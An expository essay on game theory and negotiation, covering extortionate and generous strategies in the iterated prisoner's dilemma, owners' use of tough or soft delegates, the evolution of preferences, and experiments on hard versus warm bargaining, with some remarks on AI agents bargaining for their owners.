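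A few defectors can therefore protect a population of reciprocators. While some defectors remain, unconditional cooperators earn less than Tit for Tat players and stay rare. If defectors disappear for long enough, unconditional cooperators can replace the reciprocators without lowering anyone's payoff, which leaves the population open to exploitation if defectors return.

Another way to stop the drift is to exploit unconditional cooperators. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake within two rounds. But if a Pavlov player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread by drift. Pavlov is weak against a constant defector because it cooperates every other round. With these payoffs, the defector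 averages 3, as much as it would from mutual cooperation.

### How extortion works

Tit for Tat keeps either player from getting far ahead, but a player can use the same kind of simple rule to secure an unequal split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix a linear relation between the two scores, whatever the other does. With an extortionate strategy, a player uses this to make their own gain a fixed multiple of the other's, with both gains measured from the 1 point that each would get from mutual defection.

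Take an extortioner that claims three times the other's gain. It needs to know only what happened in the last round.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain over 1 | Other's gain over 1 | Chance that extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 9/13 | −4/13 |
| Only extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Only other cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/13 | +7/13 |
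| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the extortioner goes from 1 to a 9/13 chance of cooperating, a change of −4/13. In every row this change equals

(extortioner's gain − 3 × other's gain)/13.

Over a long game the changes must average to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. The extortioner's average gain must therefore be three times the other player's. This reasoning holds however the other player plays, and it follows a proof by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

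The two gains rise and fall together, so the other player can improve its own score only by improving the extortioner's even more. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The other player then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner 41/11, or about 3.73. If the other player always defects, both average 1. No other strategy earns it more than 1.91, so its best reply is "to accede to the extortion", as Press and Dyson put it.

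Tit for Tat does not give in to the extortioner. It keeps the two players' gains equal, while the extortioner keeps its own gain at three times its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if the gains are zero, so each player gets 1. Refusing to give in is a mistake against an extortioner that will never change. An agent that gives in to one has not been exploited in the sense used here, since a tougher agent would have earned less. This conclusion changes if the extortioner would eventually drop its demand, because giving in then forgoes the 3 points a round that a firmer player could have won.

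### Whether extortion spreads

An extortioner never earns less than its opponent in the long run, but this doesn't make it successful in a population. A lone extortioner among unconditional cooperators earns 3.73 while they earn 3, so it spreads. As extortioners spread, they start to meet each other, and then they earn only 1 each. With the numbers above, the mixture balances at four extortioners for every five unconditional cooperators, much as in the hawk-dove game. Constant defectors can enter this mixture too, because they get 5 from every cooperator.

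Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which agents copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Extortion was never the most common strategy in their main comparison, but it helped cooperation emerge. An extortioner among constant defectors earns the same as they do, so extortion can spread there by drift. Once defectors are rare, the strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" can replace extortion. When agents could try any strategy that depends only on the last round, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, up to about ten agents with their settings.

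Population size matters because it determines how much an agent gains by lowering its opponent's score. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied a related coercive strategy that limits every opponent to 2 points. It earns about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it comes out ahead in a population of just these two agents. If another win-stay, lose-shift player joins, the two of its kind earn 3 from each other. Each now averages 2.5, more than the coercive player's 2.45, although each still loses to it. Very small populations thus come close to rewarding relative payoffs. In simulations with 1,024 agents, by contrast, win-stay, lose-shift drove the coercive strategy out.

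Adami and Hintze also showed that extortion might survive in a large population if coercive agents recognise their own kind and cooperate with them, because they would no longer do badly against each other as they became common. Against constant defectors, such agents take over once they make up more than 20% of the population. Against opponents that also cooperate with their own kind but defect on the coercive agents, the threshold rises to 69%. This kind of recognition would be more realistic for software agents that can identify copies of themselves than for most animals.

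A large population also offers less protection when extortioners and their victims belong to separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled microbes that evolve faster than the hosts they live in. The microbes evolved to cooperate with whatever host they had, and the hosts evolved to extort them. In one example the hosts ended up with over 90% of the gains because they were slower to adapt. By the same logic, an agent that its owner rarely updates might extort agents that keep adjusting to get the best deal they can from it.

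Within a single large population, however, generosity does better than extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that fix a relation between the two players' losses, counted from the payoff for full cooperation. When cooperation fails, the generous player takes the larger loss. It never outscores its opponent, and it scores less than one that defects. It nevertheless resists replacement in a population of N agents if the opponent's loss is at least

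(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

times its own. In a population of ten, the generous player can lose up to about 1.7 times as much as its opponent. In a very large population it can lose almost twice as much, but one that loses three times as much is too generous.

This condition assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on which strategies agents copy. Stewart and Plotkin also simulated stronger selection, in which new strategies could be any that depend on the last round. Except in very small populations, the population spent over 100 times as long near the resistant generous strategies as expected by chance. These strategies succeed because they earn the full cooperative payoff from each other and lose only a limited amount to other strategies. Other strategies can still replace them through neutral drift.

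### Extortion against people

A person facing an extortioner may refuse the best available payoff. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 people recruited from a first-year biology course at two German universities. Each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or whether the opponent was a person. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0, one tenth of the numbers used above.

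The strong extortion program, shown in the table, gained three times as much as the other player, and the mild one gained one and a half times as much. The generous programs applied the same multiples to losses, so the strong one lost three times as much as the person whenever cooperation failed. All four programs gave people a financial reason to cooperate in every round. If people had done so in a long game, extortion would have been more profitable than generosity.

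| Program | People | Program's predicted payoff per round with full cooperation | Program's actual payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 37 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 33 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, and the generous programs scored less than their opponents, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People also earned more against generous programs, making about 28 cents a round against strong generosity and about 13 cents against strong extortion, excluding the €10 everyone received for coming.

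The difference arose because people cooperated 67.7% of the time with generous programs and 34.2% of the time with extortionate ones. With generous programs, the rate rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, which may have been due to chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing against extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those playing against generous ones.

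Against strong extortion, a drop of 10 percentage points in a person's cooperation rate cost that person about 1.1 cents a round and the program about 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues therefore regard withholding cooperation as a form of costly punishment. They doubt that people simply failed to work out the best reply, because the generous programs were just as complicated and more than half the participants said equality had influenced them.

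Reciprocity could also explain much of the result. People cooperated 81% of the time after the program cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. The generous programs opened by cooperating and the extortionate ones by defecting, so even someone with no wish to punish would have cooperated less with an extortioner. Whether people are punishing or only reciprocating, the extortioner earns less, as it would against Tit for Tat.

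People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people knew they were playing a computer and had more time to learn. They ended up cooperating about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. People may see little point in punishing a machine that can't learn from it. If so, an AI agent known to be an AI might extort more successfully than a person could.

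Extortion was also profitable between people when one side had more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, in groups where players could be replaced. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

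Whether extortion pays also depends on what players are rewarded for. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less from the game than generous players in another group. The extortioners did not become more cooperative, even though their partners kept punishing them. Extortion paid only because the experimenters added a €10 bonus for being more competitive.

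## Owners who choose how tough their agents are

Giving in to an extortioner is the best reply only if the extortioner will never change, and people find it hard to convince others that they won't change. A principal can solve this problem by sending a delegate who has no authority to concede. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example, who values the machine at 100, sends an agent with irrevocable orders to pay no more than 65. A seller who would accept 60 and knows about the orders can only take 65 or lose the sale. Just by giving up the option of paying more, the buyer gains 35 and leaves the seller with a gain of 5.

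The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which covers wage talks, tariff negotiations and out-of-court settlements. His later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, repeats the essay's central claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling had the idea as a graduate student, then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

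The seller can use the same tactic, but if its agent has orders to accept no less than 95, there is no sale. Deadlock is less of a danger when agents can concede but face a penalty for doing so. Dutta models that case in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

The orders must also bind the principal who gave them. If the seller can phone the buyer and offer the machine at 75, the buyer will be tempted to overrule the agent. *Commitments with Third Parties* shows that if principal, agent and opponent can all keep talking, the principal never does better with an agent than alone. To benefit, the principal must either stop communicating with the agent or keep the agent and the opponent apart.

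### Two firms that choose how much to produce

An agent's orders can also help its owner by making the agent more aggressive, even if they leave it free to react. In 1985 John Vickers modelled firms whose owners reward managers for output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed a close variant that rewards sales revenue. Take two firms that make the same product and each decide how much to produce. The margin on each unit, its price minus its cost, is

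margin = 12 − total output.

If a manager cares only about profit and the rival firm produces q, the manager does best by producing (12 − q)/2. If both managers do this, each firm produces 4 units at a margin of 4 per unit and earns a profit of 16.

Now one owner offers a bonus of 3 for every unit sold, and lowers the manager's fixed salary so that total pay stays the same. The manager will produce (15 − q)/2. The rival's manager knows about the bonus, expects higher output and cuts back. The aggressive firm produces 6 and its rival produces 3. The margin falls to 3, but the aggressive firm sells enough to earn 18, while its rival earns 9.

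The rival's owner can also do better by paying a bonus. Against a bonus of 3, the rival's best bonus would raise its profit from 9 to about 10.1, so its ordinary manager is being exploited. When each owner's bonus is the best response to the other's, both pay 2.4 per unit.

| | Outputs | Margin | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner pays a bonus | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One owner pays 3 per unit | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
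| Both owners pay 2.4 per unit | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Each owner gains by making its agent tougher, but when both do so, both earn less than if neither had. If the only choice is between no bonus and a bonus of 2.4, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Paying the bonus raises an owner's profit from 16 to 17.9 if the other pays none, and from 10.2 to 11.5 if the other pays it too. Customers gain because output rises and the price falls.

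A monopolist has no rival to influence and so no reason to pay the bonus. Fershtman and Judd also show that the bonus shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows, but it can still greatly reduce profits when there are many firms. With ten firms in this example, each owner pays a bonus of about 1.1 and earns 0.14, whereas each would have earned 1.19 if all ten had used ordinary managers.

The aggressive owner profits only because the rival's manager reacts. If the rival's owner had ordered its manager to produce 4 whatever happened, the first owner's best choice would be to produce 4 as well. So an agent can protect itself by refusing to adjust, without becoming more aggressive. But Fershtman and Judd point out that owners usually hire managers to respond to changes in demand and costs that the owners can't see, and a manager with fixed orders can't do that.

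### Two firms that choose their prices

The advantage of toughness reverses when firms compete on price. Fershtman and Judd consider two firms with similar but not identical products, so that a firm that raises its price loses some customers to the other but keeps the rest. Suppose that each firm sells

20 − 3 × its own margin + 2 × its rival's margin.

Two profit-maximising managers each set a margin of 5, sell 15 units and earn 75. Then one owner penalises its manager for each unit sold, which makes the manager less eager to undercut. This manager raises the margin to about 5.7. The rival can then charge more without losing as many customers, so it raises its own margin to about 5.2. The softer firm earns 76.2 and the rival 82.3.

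The softer firm has fallen behind its rival but earns more than before, so an owner who cares about absolute payoffs would keep the soft manager. If each owner chooses the best penalty given the other's, both margins rise to 6 and both firms earn 84. Neither soft manager is being exploited then, because an owner who went back to an ordinary manager would earn only 82.7.

Fershtman and Judd note that this restraint moves prices towards the monopoly level. Customers therefore pay more, and a regulator might see two conciliatory pricing agents as a cartel.

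### Whether the other side yields or resists

In both markets, the effect of toughness depends on how the other side responds. When a firm commits to producing more, its rival does best by producing less, so toughness makes the rival yield. Economists call these choices strategic substitutes. They call the choices strategic complements when toughness makes the rival tougher, as when a firm commits to a lower price and its rival does best by cutting its own. Fershtman and Judd conclude that owners will push their agents in whichever direction makes the other agents behave in ways that benefit the owners. An owner can do this through pay, or by hiring someone already known for the desired temperament.

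Two owners in the same market may want managers with opposite temperaments. Suppose one firm sets a price while the other, for technical reasons, has to fix a quantity. The price-setter's owner wants an aggressive manager, because the other firm will respond by cutting output. The quantity-setter's owner may want a soft manager, because holding back output encourages the price-setter to keep prices high.

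The same agent can yield in one situation and resist in another. *Peaceability and Conflict* (Critoph and Hotte, 2022) studies two parties that can accept an agreed division of a prize or fight for more. A party that attacks a peaceful one takes the whole prize. If both fight, they destroy part of it. Each party also has some aversion to fighting, which lowers its utility whenever it fights.

In one example, an agent with an aversion to fighting of 3 is competing for a prize of 10. If its agreed share is 5 and it could get 2 from a fight, it will attack a peaceful opponent, because the other 5 outweighs its aversion, but yield to an attacker, because the 2 does not. Critoph and Hotte call an agent in this situation an opportunist. If its agreed share is 8 and it could get 5 from a fight, it will leave a peaceful opponent alone, because only 2 remains to take, but fight an attacker, because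 the 5 outweighs its aversion. They call an agent in this situation a matcher. Visible toughness helps against an opportunist but starts a fight with a matcher.

An owner who wants a tough agent needs to know both the other side's position and its temperament. Critoph and Hotte find that belligerence can help a weak party, but it can backfire if the party even slightly overestimates how much its opponent dislikes fighting.

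### Dispositions that evolve

Tough agents can become common without anyone choosing toughness if owners copy the agents that have earned the most. Economists study this process as the evolution of preferences. In the approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, agents act on their preferences, but selection depends on what they earn.

An agent known to reject insulting offers, even at a loss to itself, can get better ones. If someone has 10 to divide and can offer either 1 or 4, they will offer 4 to an agent known to reject 1, and 1 to an agent known to accept anything. The willingness to reject works like Schelling's delegate, except that it is part of the agent's own character.

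*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proved that such cases are typical. It studied games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's preferences. In almost every such game, and for almost every kind of distortion, a player earns more if its preferences differ to some degree from its real payoff. Selection for higher payoffs will therefore not produce a population that cares only about payoffs.

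The market where firms choose quantities shows why. A manager with a bonus of 0.3 produces slightly too much. If the rival kept producing 4, this would cost the owner only about 0.02, because small deviations from the best output barely reduce profit. But a rival that sees the bonus cuts back to 3.9, and the owner's profit rises from 16 to 16.38, a gain much larger than the direct loss.

The theorem covers altruism as well as spite, so it does not show that toughness is generally better. A little spite hurts wherever a little altruism helps, and vice versa. In the examples above, a spiteful manager would help its owner when firms choose quantities, and an altruistic one would help when they choose prices. Heifetz and colleagues also analyse a market much like the one with quantities, where selection leads managers to overvalue their own output. As the two products become interchangeable,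 this bias approaches 2.4, the same as the bonus that owners would choose. Selection can therefore leave both sides poorer, just as deliberate choice does. The result still holds if each side sees the other's preferences with limited error.

Hidden preferences change the outcome. In 2001 Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that when agents in a large population meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, selection favours those that maximise their own payoff. In the example with 10 to divide, the proposer now has to guess whether the other agent would reject 1, so offering 4 is worthwhile only if more than a third of agents would. Below that share, proposers offer 1, so agents that reject it get nothing and agents that accept it get 1. Above that share, both kinds get 4 because the risk of rejection protects accepting agents too, so rejecting agents never earn more than accepting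 ones.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) compared hidden and visible preferences in *Evolution of Preferences*, and allowed agents to have any preferences. When preferences are hidden, only equilibria of the original game can be stable, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When they are visible, only outcomes that give the population its highest possible average payoff can be stable, because a newcomer can disrupt any other outcome by treating everyone else as they treat each other while cooperating with its own kind. The two firms did worse than this when both paid bonuses because their owners could adjust only how much a manager valued sales.

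Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that a bad equilibrium may become unstable even if agents only rarely see each other's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on how much each signal reveals about the other agent. If it reveals almost nothing, every strict equilibrium, one where any player would lose by switching alone, remains stable however often signals arrive. Rare but informative signals may therefore destabilise a bad equilibrium more than frequent, vague ones.

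Assortment can support softer preferences even when they are hidden. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Alger and Weibull let agents meet their own type with some extra probability r. Selection then favours agents that put weight r on what they would earn if the other side acted as they do, and the remaining weight on their own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting on one at 5 − 4r, so it prefers to cooperate once r is above 1/2. In the market with quantities, an r of 0.2 leads each manager to produce 3.75 instead of 4, and each firm earns 16.9, compared with 11.52 when managers are visibly aggressive.

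### What a counterpart can see, and what an owner can change

The value of a tough disposition in an AI agent depends on whether counterparts can see it. If an owner secretly offers the bonus of 3, its manager produces 5.5 while the rival still produces 4, and the owner earns 13.75 instead of 16. Counterparts can learn about an AI agent by dealing with it repeatedly. They may also be able to buy the same model and test it in private, though the owner's instructions could make the real agent behave differently.

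It also matters whether the owner can change the disposition in secret. Suppose an owner announces the bonus of 3 and the rival cuts its output to 3. The owner then does best by secretly telling its manager to maximise profit instead. The manager produces 4.5, and the owner earns 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut back, so both firms return to earning 16. Soft agents have the same problem under price competition, because an owner whose rival has already raised its price can gain by secretly undercutting it.

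Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change managers' contracts, so rivals have time to learn their terms. An AI agent's owner can easily rewrite its instructions between negotiations, so a counterpart has less reason to rely on what it learned in earlier ones. Retraining the underlying model is slower and more expensive, and a firm that rents a model from a developer may not be able to do it at all. Dispositions from training are therefore probably more credible than those from instructions.

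Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reached a related conclusion about human agents. A hidden contract whose only purpose is to influence the other side generally cannot commit an agent. But terms that an owner adopts for other reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may commit the agent as a side effect. A developer might similarly train a model to be accommodating because customers like it, which would give every firm that uses it a credibly soft agent. This could help the firms if they compete on price, but hurt them if rivals respond to softness by taking more.

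Software may also let owners make commitments more precise than a general temperament. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could become much better at showing each other their internal workings and making conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that delegates can support cooperative outcomes even in games played only once. If the two managers could read each other's instructions, each owner could tell its manager to produce 3 if the other manager had the same instructions, and 4 otherwise. Each firm would then earn 18, as much as a lone aggressor earns against an ordinary manager.

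## Tough and soft bargaining in experiments with people

In the models so far, each side looks for its best reply. People don't always do this. Hilbe and colleagues found that students gave up money rather than cooperate with an extortionate program. People might also spare a soft opponent they could exploit, which would make softness safer than it is in the models. Psychologists tested this during the Cold War, when a government considering a concession had to guess whether its rival would make one too or press harder. The US Office of Naval Research paid for one series of experiments, which Morton Deutsch ran at Columbia University's Teachers College.

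### Pacifists in bargaining games

*The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, by Keiffer and Deutsch, cites six works showing that a bargainer who always cooperates will be exploited. One of them is *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965). Keiffer and Deutsch limit the claim to opponents who want to earn as much as possible or to beat the other side.

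In one of the six, Solomon (1960) had people play the prisoner's dilemma with a stooge, an accomplice who follows a script. A stooge who always cooperated got little cooperation or goodwill in return, and one who always defected also got little cooperation. A stooge who copied the other player's behaviour got the most cooperation, and people liked this stooge best.

Keiffer and Deutsch repeated the comparison with 192 people aged 18 to 55, recruited at Teachers College and through the actors' union in New York. They told everyone to make as much money as possible. Each person believed they were playing other people, but for most of the session the opponent was a program that always cooperated, always defected or played Tit for Tat. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) gives the payoffs. Each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and lost 10 cents if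 both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the other lost 20 cents. Over 30 rounds, two simple ways of playing would have earned the following amounts.

| Program | Person always cooperates | Person always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Person +$3.00, program +$3.00 | Person +$6.00, program −$6.00 |
| Tit for Tat | Person +$3.00, program +$3.00 | Person −$2.70, program −$3.10 |
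| Always defects | Person −$6.00, program +$6.00 | Person −$3.00, program −$3.00 |

With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a player 10 cents compared with defecting, and always leaves the other player 30 cents better off. A selfish person therefore has a reason to cooperate only if it makes the program cooperate more often in the next round, and the increase has to be large enough:

(chance that the program cooperates after cooperation) − (chance that it cooperates after defection) > 1/3.

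The difference is 1 for Tit for Tat and zero for a program that always cooperates or one that always defects. Solomon's two unsuccessful stooges behaved in opposite ways, but neither gave people a reason to cooperate.

By the same numbers, the program gives up 10 cents a round when it always cooperates instead of always defecting. It recovers this only if people cooperate with it in at least an extra third of the rounds. If the increase is smaller, the program would have earned more by defecting, so it has been exploited in the sense used here.

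People in the experiment cooperated most with Tit for Tat. Keiffer and Deutsch also measured exploitation, which they defined as the share of times that someone defected when they expected the other side to cooperate. In five of the six versions of the game, people exploited the unconditional cooperator most and Tit for Tat least. They expected more cooperation from the unconditional cooperator than from either of the other programs, so they had not misjudged it.

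The samples were very small. Each person played against the programs one after another, and the earlier programs affected how people treated the later ones. The researchers therefore analysed only the first 30 rounds, which left six people, or six groups, for each combination of program and game.

### When people spare the pacifist

In the exception among the six versions, only the wording had changed. In three versions, Keiffer and Deutsch listed how each choice would affect the person's own earnings and the other player's, instead of showing the combined payoffs.

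| Version | If you cooperate | If you defect |
|---|---|---|
| First | You get 0, the other gains 10 | You gain 10, the other loses 20 |
| Second | You lose 10, the other gains 20 | You get 0, the other loses 10 |
| Third | You gain 10, the other gets 0 | You gain 20, the other loses 30 |

All three versions produce the same final payoffs. In the third, for example, two cooperators gain 10 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gains 20 and the other ends up with 10 − 30 = −20. Yet people cooperated with the pacifist significantly more in the third version than in any other game, and least in the first two.

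Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that the third version inclined people to cooperate from the start, and that the pacifist then rewarded them for it. The wording may have had this effect because it made cooperation look like taking a modest profit without hurting anyone, rather than like giving a gift, as in the first two versions. Defecting in the third version means costing someone 30 cents to gain an extra 10. If so, a conciliatory agent could lower its risk by making it easy to see how much taking advantage of it would hurt it. This would work on counterparts that have some reluctance to do harm, which a seller's program may not have.

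A soft party can also protect itself by retaliating somewhat reliably. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had 41 West German teenagers play three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their last move only with a certain probability. The teenagers adjusted their level of cooperation to how reliably the computer reciprocated. If a program copies with probability q and otherwise does the opposite, its probability of cooperating is 2q − 1 higher after the other player cooperates than after they defect. With Deutsch's payoffs, cooperating with it therefore earns more than defecting once q is above 2/3.

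The expectation of cooperation alone gave a player less protection against defection. Deutsch's 1966 report describes another set of experiments in which people cooperated 51% of the time when they expected the other player to cooperate and 22% of the time when they expected a defection. The 51% rate rose to 68% when the other player had also cooperated in the previous round.

### Turning the other cheek

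The prisoner's dilemma offers only two moves, so a player who stops cooperating also harms the other side. Real bargainers have more options. In 1967 Deutsch and colleagues published an experiment with a richer game, in which players divided their effort among several activities. They compared three ways a stooge could respond to hostility: with kindness, with punishment to deter it, or with a "non-punitive" strategy of neither retaliating nor letting the other player gain from the hostility.

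According to Keiffer and Deutsch, the non-punitive strategy drew the most cooperation. This is the strategy of the bargainer in the first section, who walks away from a bad offer without starting a fight. The result suggests that an agent can protect itself without being vengeful, as long as it can deny the other side any gain from attacking. In many negotiations it can do this by leaving, but a party that cannot leave may have no option except punishment.

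Deutsch's next annual report under the same title, *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (1967), lists several flaws in the experiment. The researchers had distributed men and women unevenly across the conditions. They had also discarded many people who cooperated so readily that they never saw how the stooge responded to hostility. And the results agreed so well with Deutsch's expectations that he worried the experimenters had influenced them. His team automated the procedure and ran the experiment again.

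The results were mostly the same, except in a condition called "Reformed Sinner", in which the stooge behaved aggressively at first and then turned the other cheek. This switch was less effective in the second experiment. People may reasonably doubt kindness from someone who has just attacked them, and an AI agent would presumably meet the same doubt if its owner switched it from tough to soft halfway through a series of deals.

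Another experiment in the same report shows how an undemanding partner can lose respect. Yakov Epstein told 60 people that they could earn 20 cents in a round by letting another participant receive an electric shock, or give up the money and spare them. The other participant, who did not exist, asked to be spared and always made the choice that earned nothing. Epstein led some people to like this person and others to dislike them by varying how similar the person's opinions seemed to their own. He also told half the people that they would hear an unpleasant tone whenever they chose the money.

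| | Liked the other | Disliked the other | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant tone | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| No tone | 4.8 | 11.5 | 9.8 |

The table shows the average number of times people spared their partner. Without the tone, people who liked their partner spared them less than half as often as people who disliked them. Epstein had expected the opposite and explained the result only afterwards. He suggested that people thought a likeable partner was intelligent, and took the money at first to invite the partner to take turns, so that both could earn something. The partner never took a turn. He thought people then justified themselves by thinking less of the partner, and went on taking the money. They did rate the partner as significantly less intelligent at the end.

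This explanation came after the results, and each group had only about ten people. But if it is right, the soft party did badly partly because they asked for nothing. Even a partner who wanted a fair arrangement could not reach one with someone who made no claims, so the arrangement became unfair by default.

Researchers later studied when a pacifist might do better. Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, tested eight variables that might limit an opponent's violence and exploitation. Gruder and Duslak (1973), in *Elicitation of Cooperation by Retaliatory and Nonretaliatory Strategies in a Mixed-Motive Game*, objected that earlier experiments had confounded retaliation with other differences between strategies. They compared a pacifist with opponents that retaliated a little or a lot. Their objection applies to Keiffer and Deutsch, for example,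 because Tit for Tat both responds to what people do and cooperates less often than a pacifist, and either difference may lead a person to cooperate.

### Hard and soft lines over a price

Most negotiations differ from the prisoner's dilemma. When two people bargain over a price, for example, each sees the other's offers and can refuse the deal. Researchers call a negotiation distributive if whatever one side gains, the other loses.

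*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 34 studies of distributive negotiation. Hard bargaining, which typically means high demands and small concessions, led to better economic results. Soft bargaining led to better results for the relationship, such as how the two sides felt about the negotiation. The first finding is based on 135 measured effects and the second on only 30.

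The advantage of toughness depended on the setting. *Negotiation strategies*, a trade-press report on the meta-analysis, gives the number of participants as over 7,000. It quotes Hüffmeier as saying that toughness works especially well when the two sides can see each other. He thought dominance was probably easier to signal across a table than by telephone or online. AI agents usually bargain in text, so a tough agent may gain less from its manner than a tough person does in a meeting, though its demands would still affect the outcome.

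The economic result also needs care because negotiation researchers mostly study how good an agreement is, and less often whether people reach one at all. A tough bargainer can get more from each deal it closes but earn less overall if more of its talks fail, so leaving failed talks out of a comparison could lead to choosing the wrong agent.

Hard bargaining plausibly makes deadlock more common, but the older experiments on this used small samples and very simple tasks, and their results were mixed. Deadlock also depends on what the two sides would lose without a deal. Deutsch's 1967 report summarises a bargaining experiment that psychologists ran in eight laboratories, three in Europe and five in the United States. People were more likely to reach an agreement the more it was worth compared with having none. A tough agent is therefore less likely to end in deadlock when both sides badly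 need the deal.

Besides the immediate risk of deadlock, tough bargaining can lead to later losses. Someone who feels badly treated may retaliate in the next negotiation or take their business elsewhere. A buyer who squeezes an extra 5 out of a supplier ends up worse off if they lose a later deal worth more than 5 as a result. An experiment in which two strangers meet once cannot detect such losses. The relationship results in the meta-analysis may be an early sign of them, but researchers would have to follow the same pairs through several deals to measure them in money.

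### Warm words and high targets

Bargainers can be tough in what they demand or in how they talk. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* separates the two by having negotiators make the same first offer in either a "warm and friendly" or a "tough and firm" style. The researchers also trained a language-processing program to measure how the styles differed, and found that warm messages were mainly longer and more polite.

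The tough style brought better economic results. A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2020) describes four experiments, some in the laboratory and some in the field. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that warm buyers paid 15% more because sellers made them more aggressive counter-offers.

The buyer in the earlier example values the machine at 100. Paying 15% more would mean paying 92 instead of 80, which would reduce the buyer's gain from 20 to 8. A modest difference in price can therefore remove more than half of one side's gain from a deal.

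The first offers were the same, so sellers cannot have been reacting to a lower demand. They probably took friendliness as a sign that the buyer would concede later. The last section described the same problem with visible dispositions, where a rival takes more from an agent it knows to be soft. A firm could therefore get worse deals by making its agent sound accommodating, even if the agent has strict instructions on price. But people may read less into a chatbot's politeness, since they expect it from every chatbot.

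These experiments assigned people a bargaining style, so they provide little evidence about people who are warm by temperament. A naturally agreeable negotiator may also value the relationship and accept a somewhat worse price to keep it. Whether they concede too much depends on what the relationship is worth to them. For an agent acting on someone else's behalf, it depends on what the relationship is worth to the principal, and an agent trained to please everyone may treat a stranger the same as a supplier of ten years.

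A demanding goal might offset some of this. Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020), in *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, combined the research on negotiators' goals in distributive negotiations and in integrative ones, where the two sides can both gain by trading things they value differently. In both kinds, negotiators with more difficult goals got better individual results, but making the goal more specific had no clear effect on those results.

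An owner could therefore give a friendly agent a high target rather than an unfriendly personality. The agent would have to keep to that target when the other side pushes, and setting it too high would bring back the risk of deadlock. The two findings come from separate research, so it is still a guess that a high target would offset the disadvantage of a warm manner.

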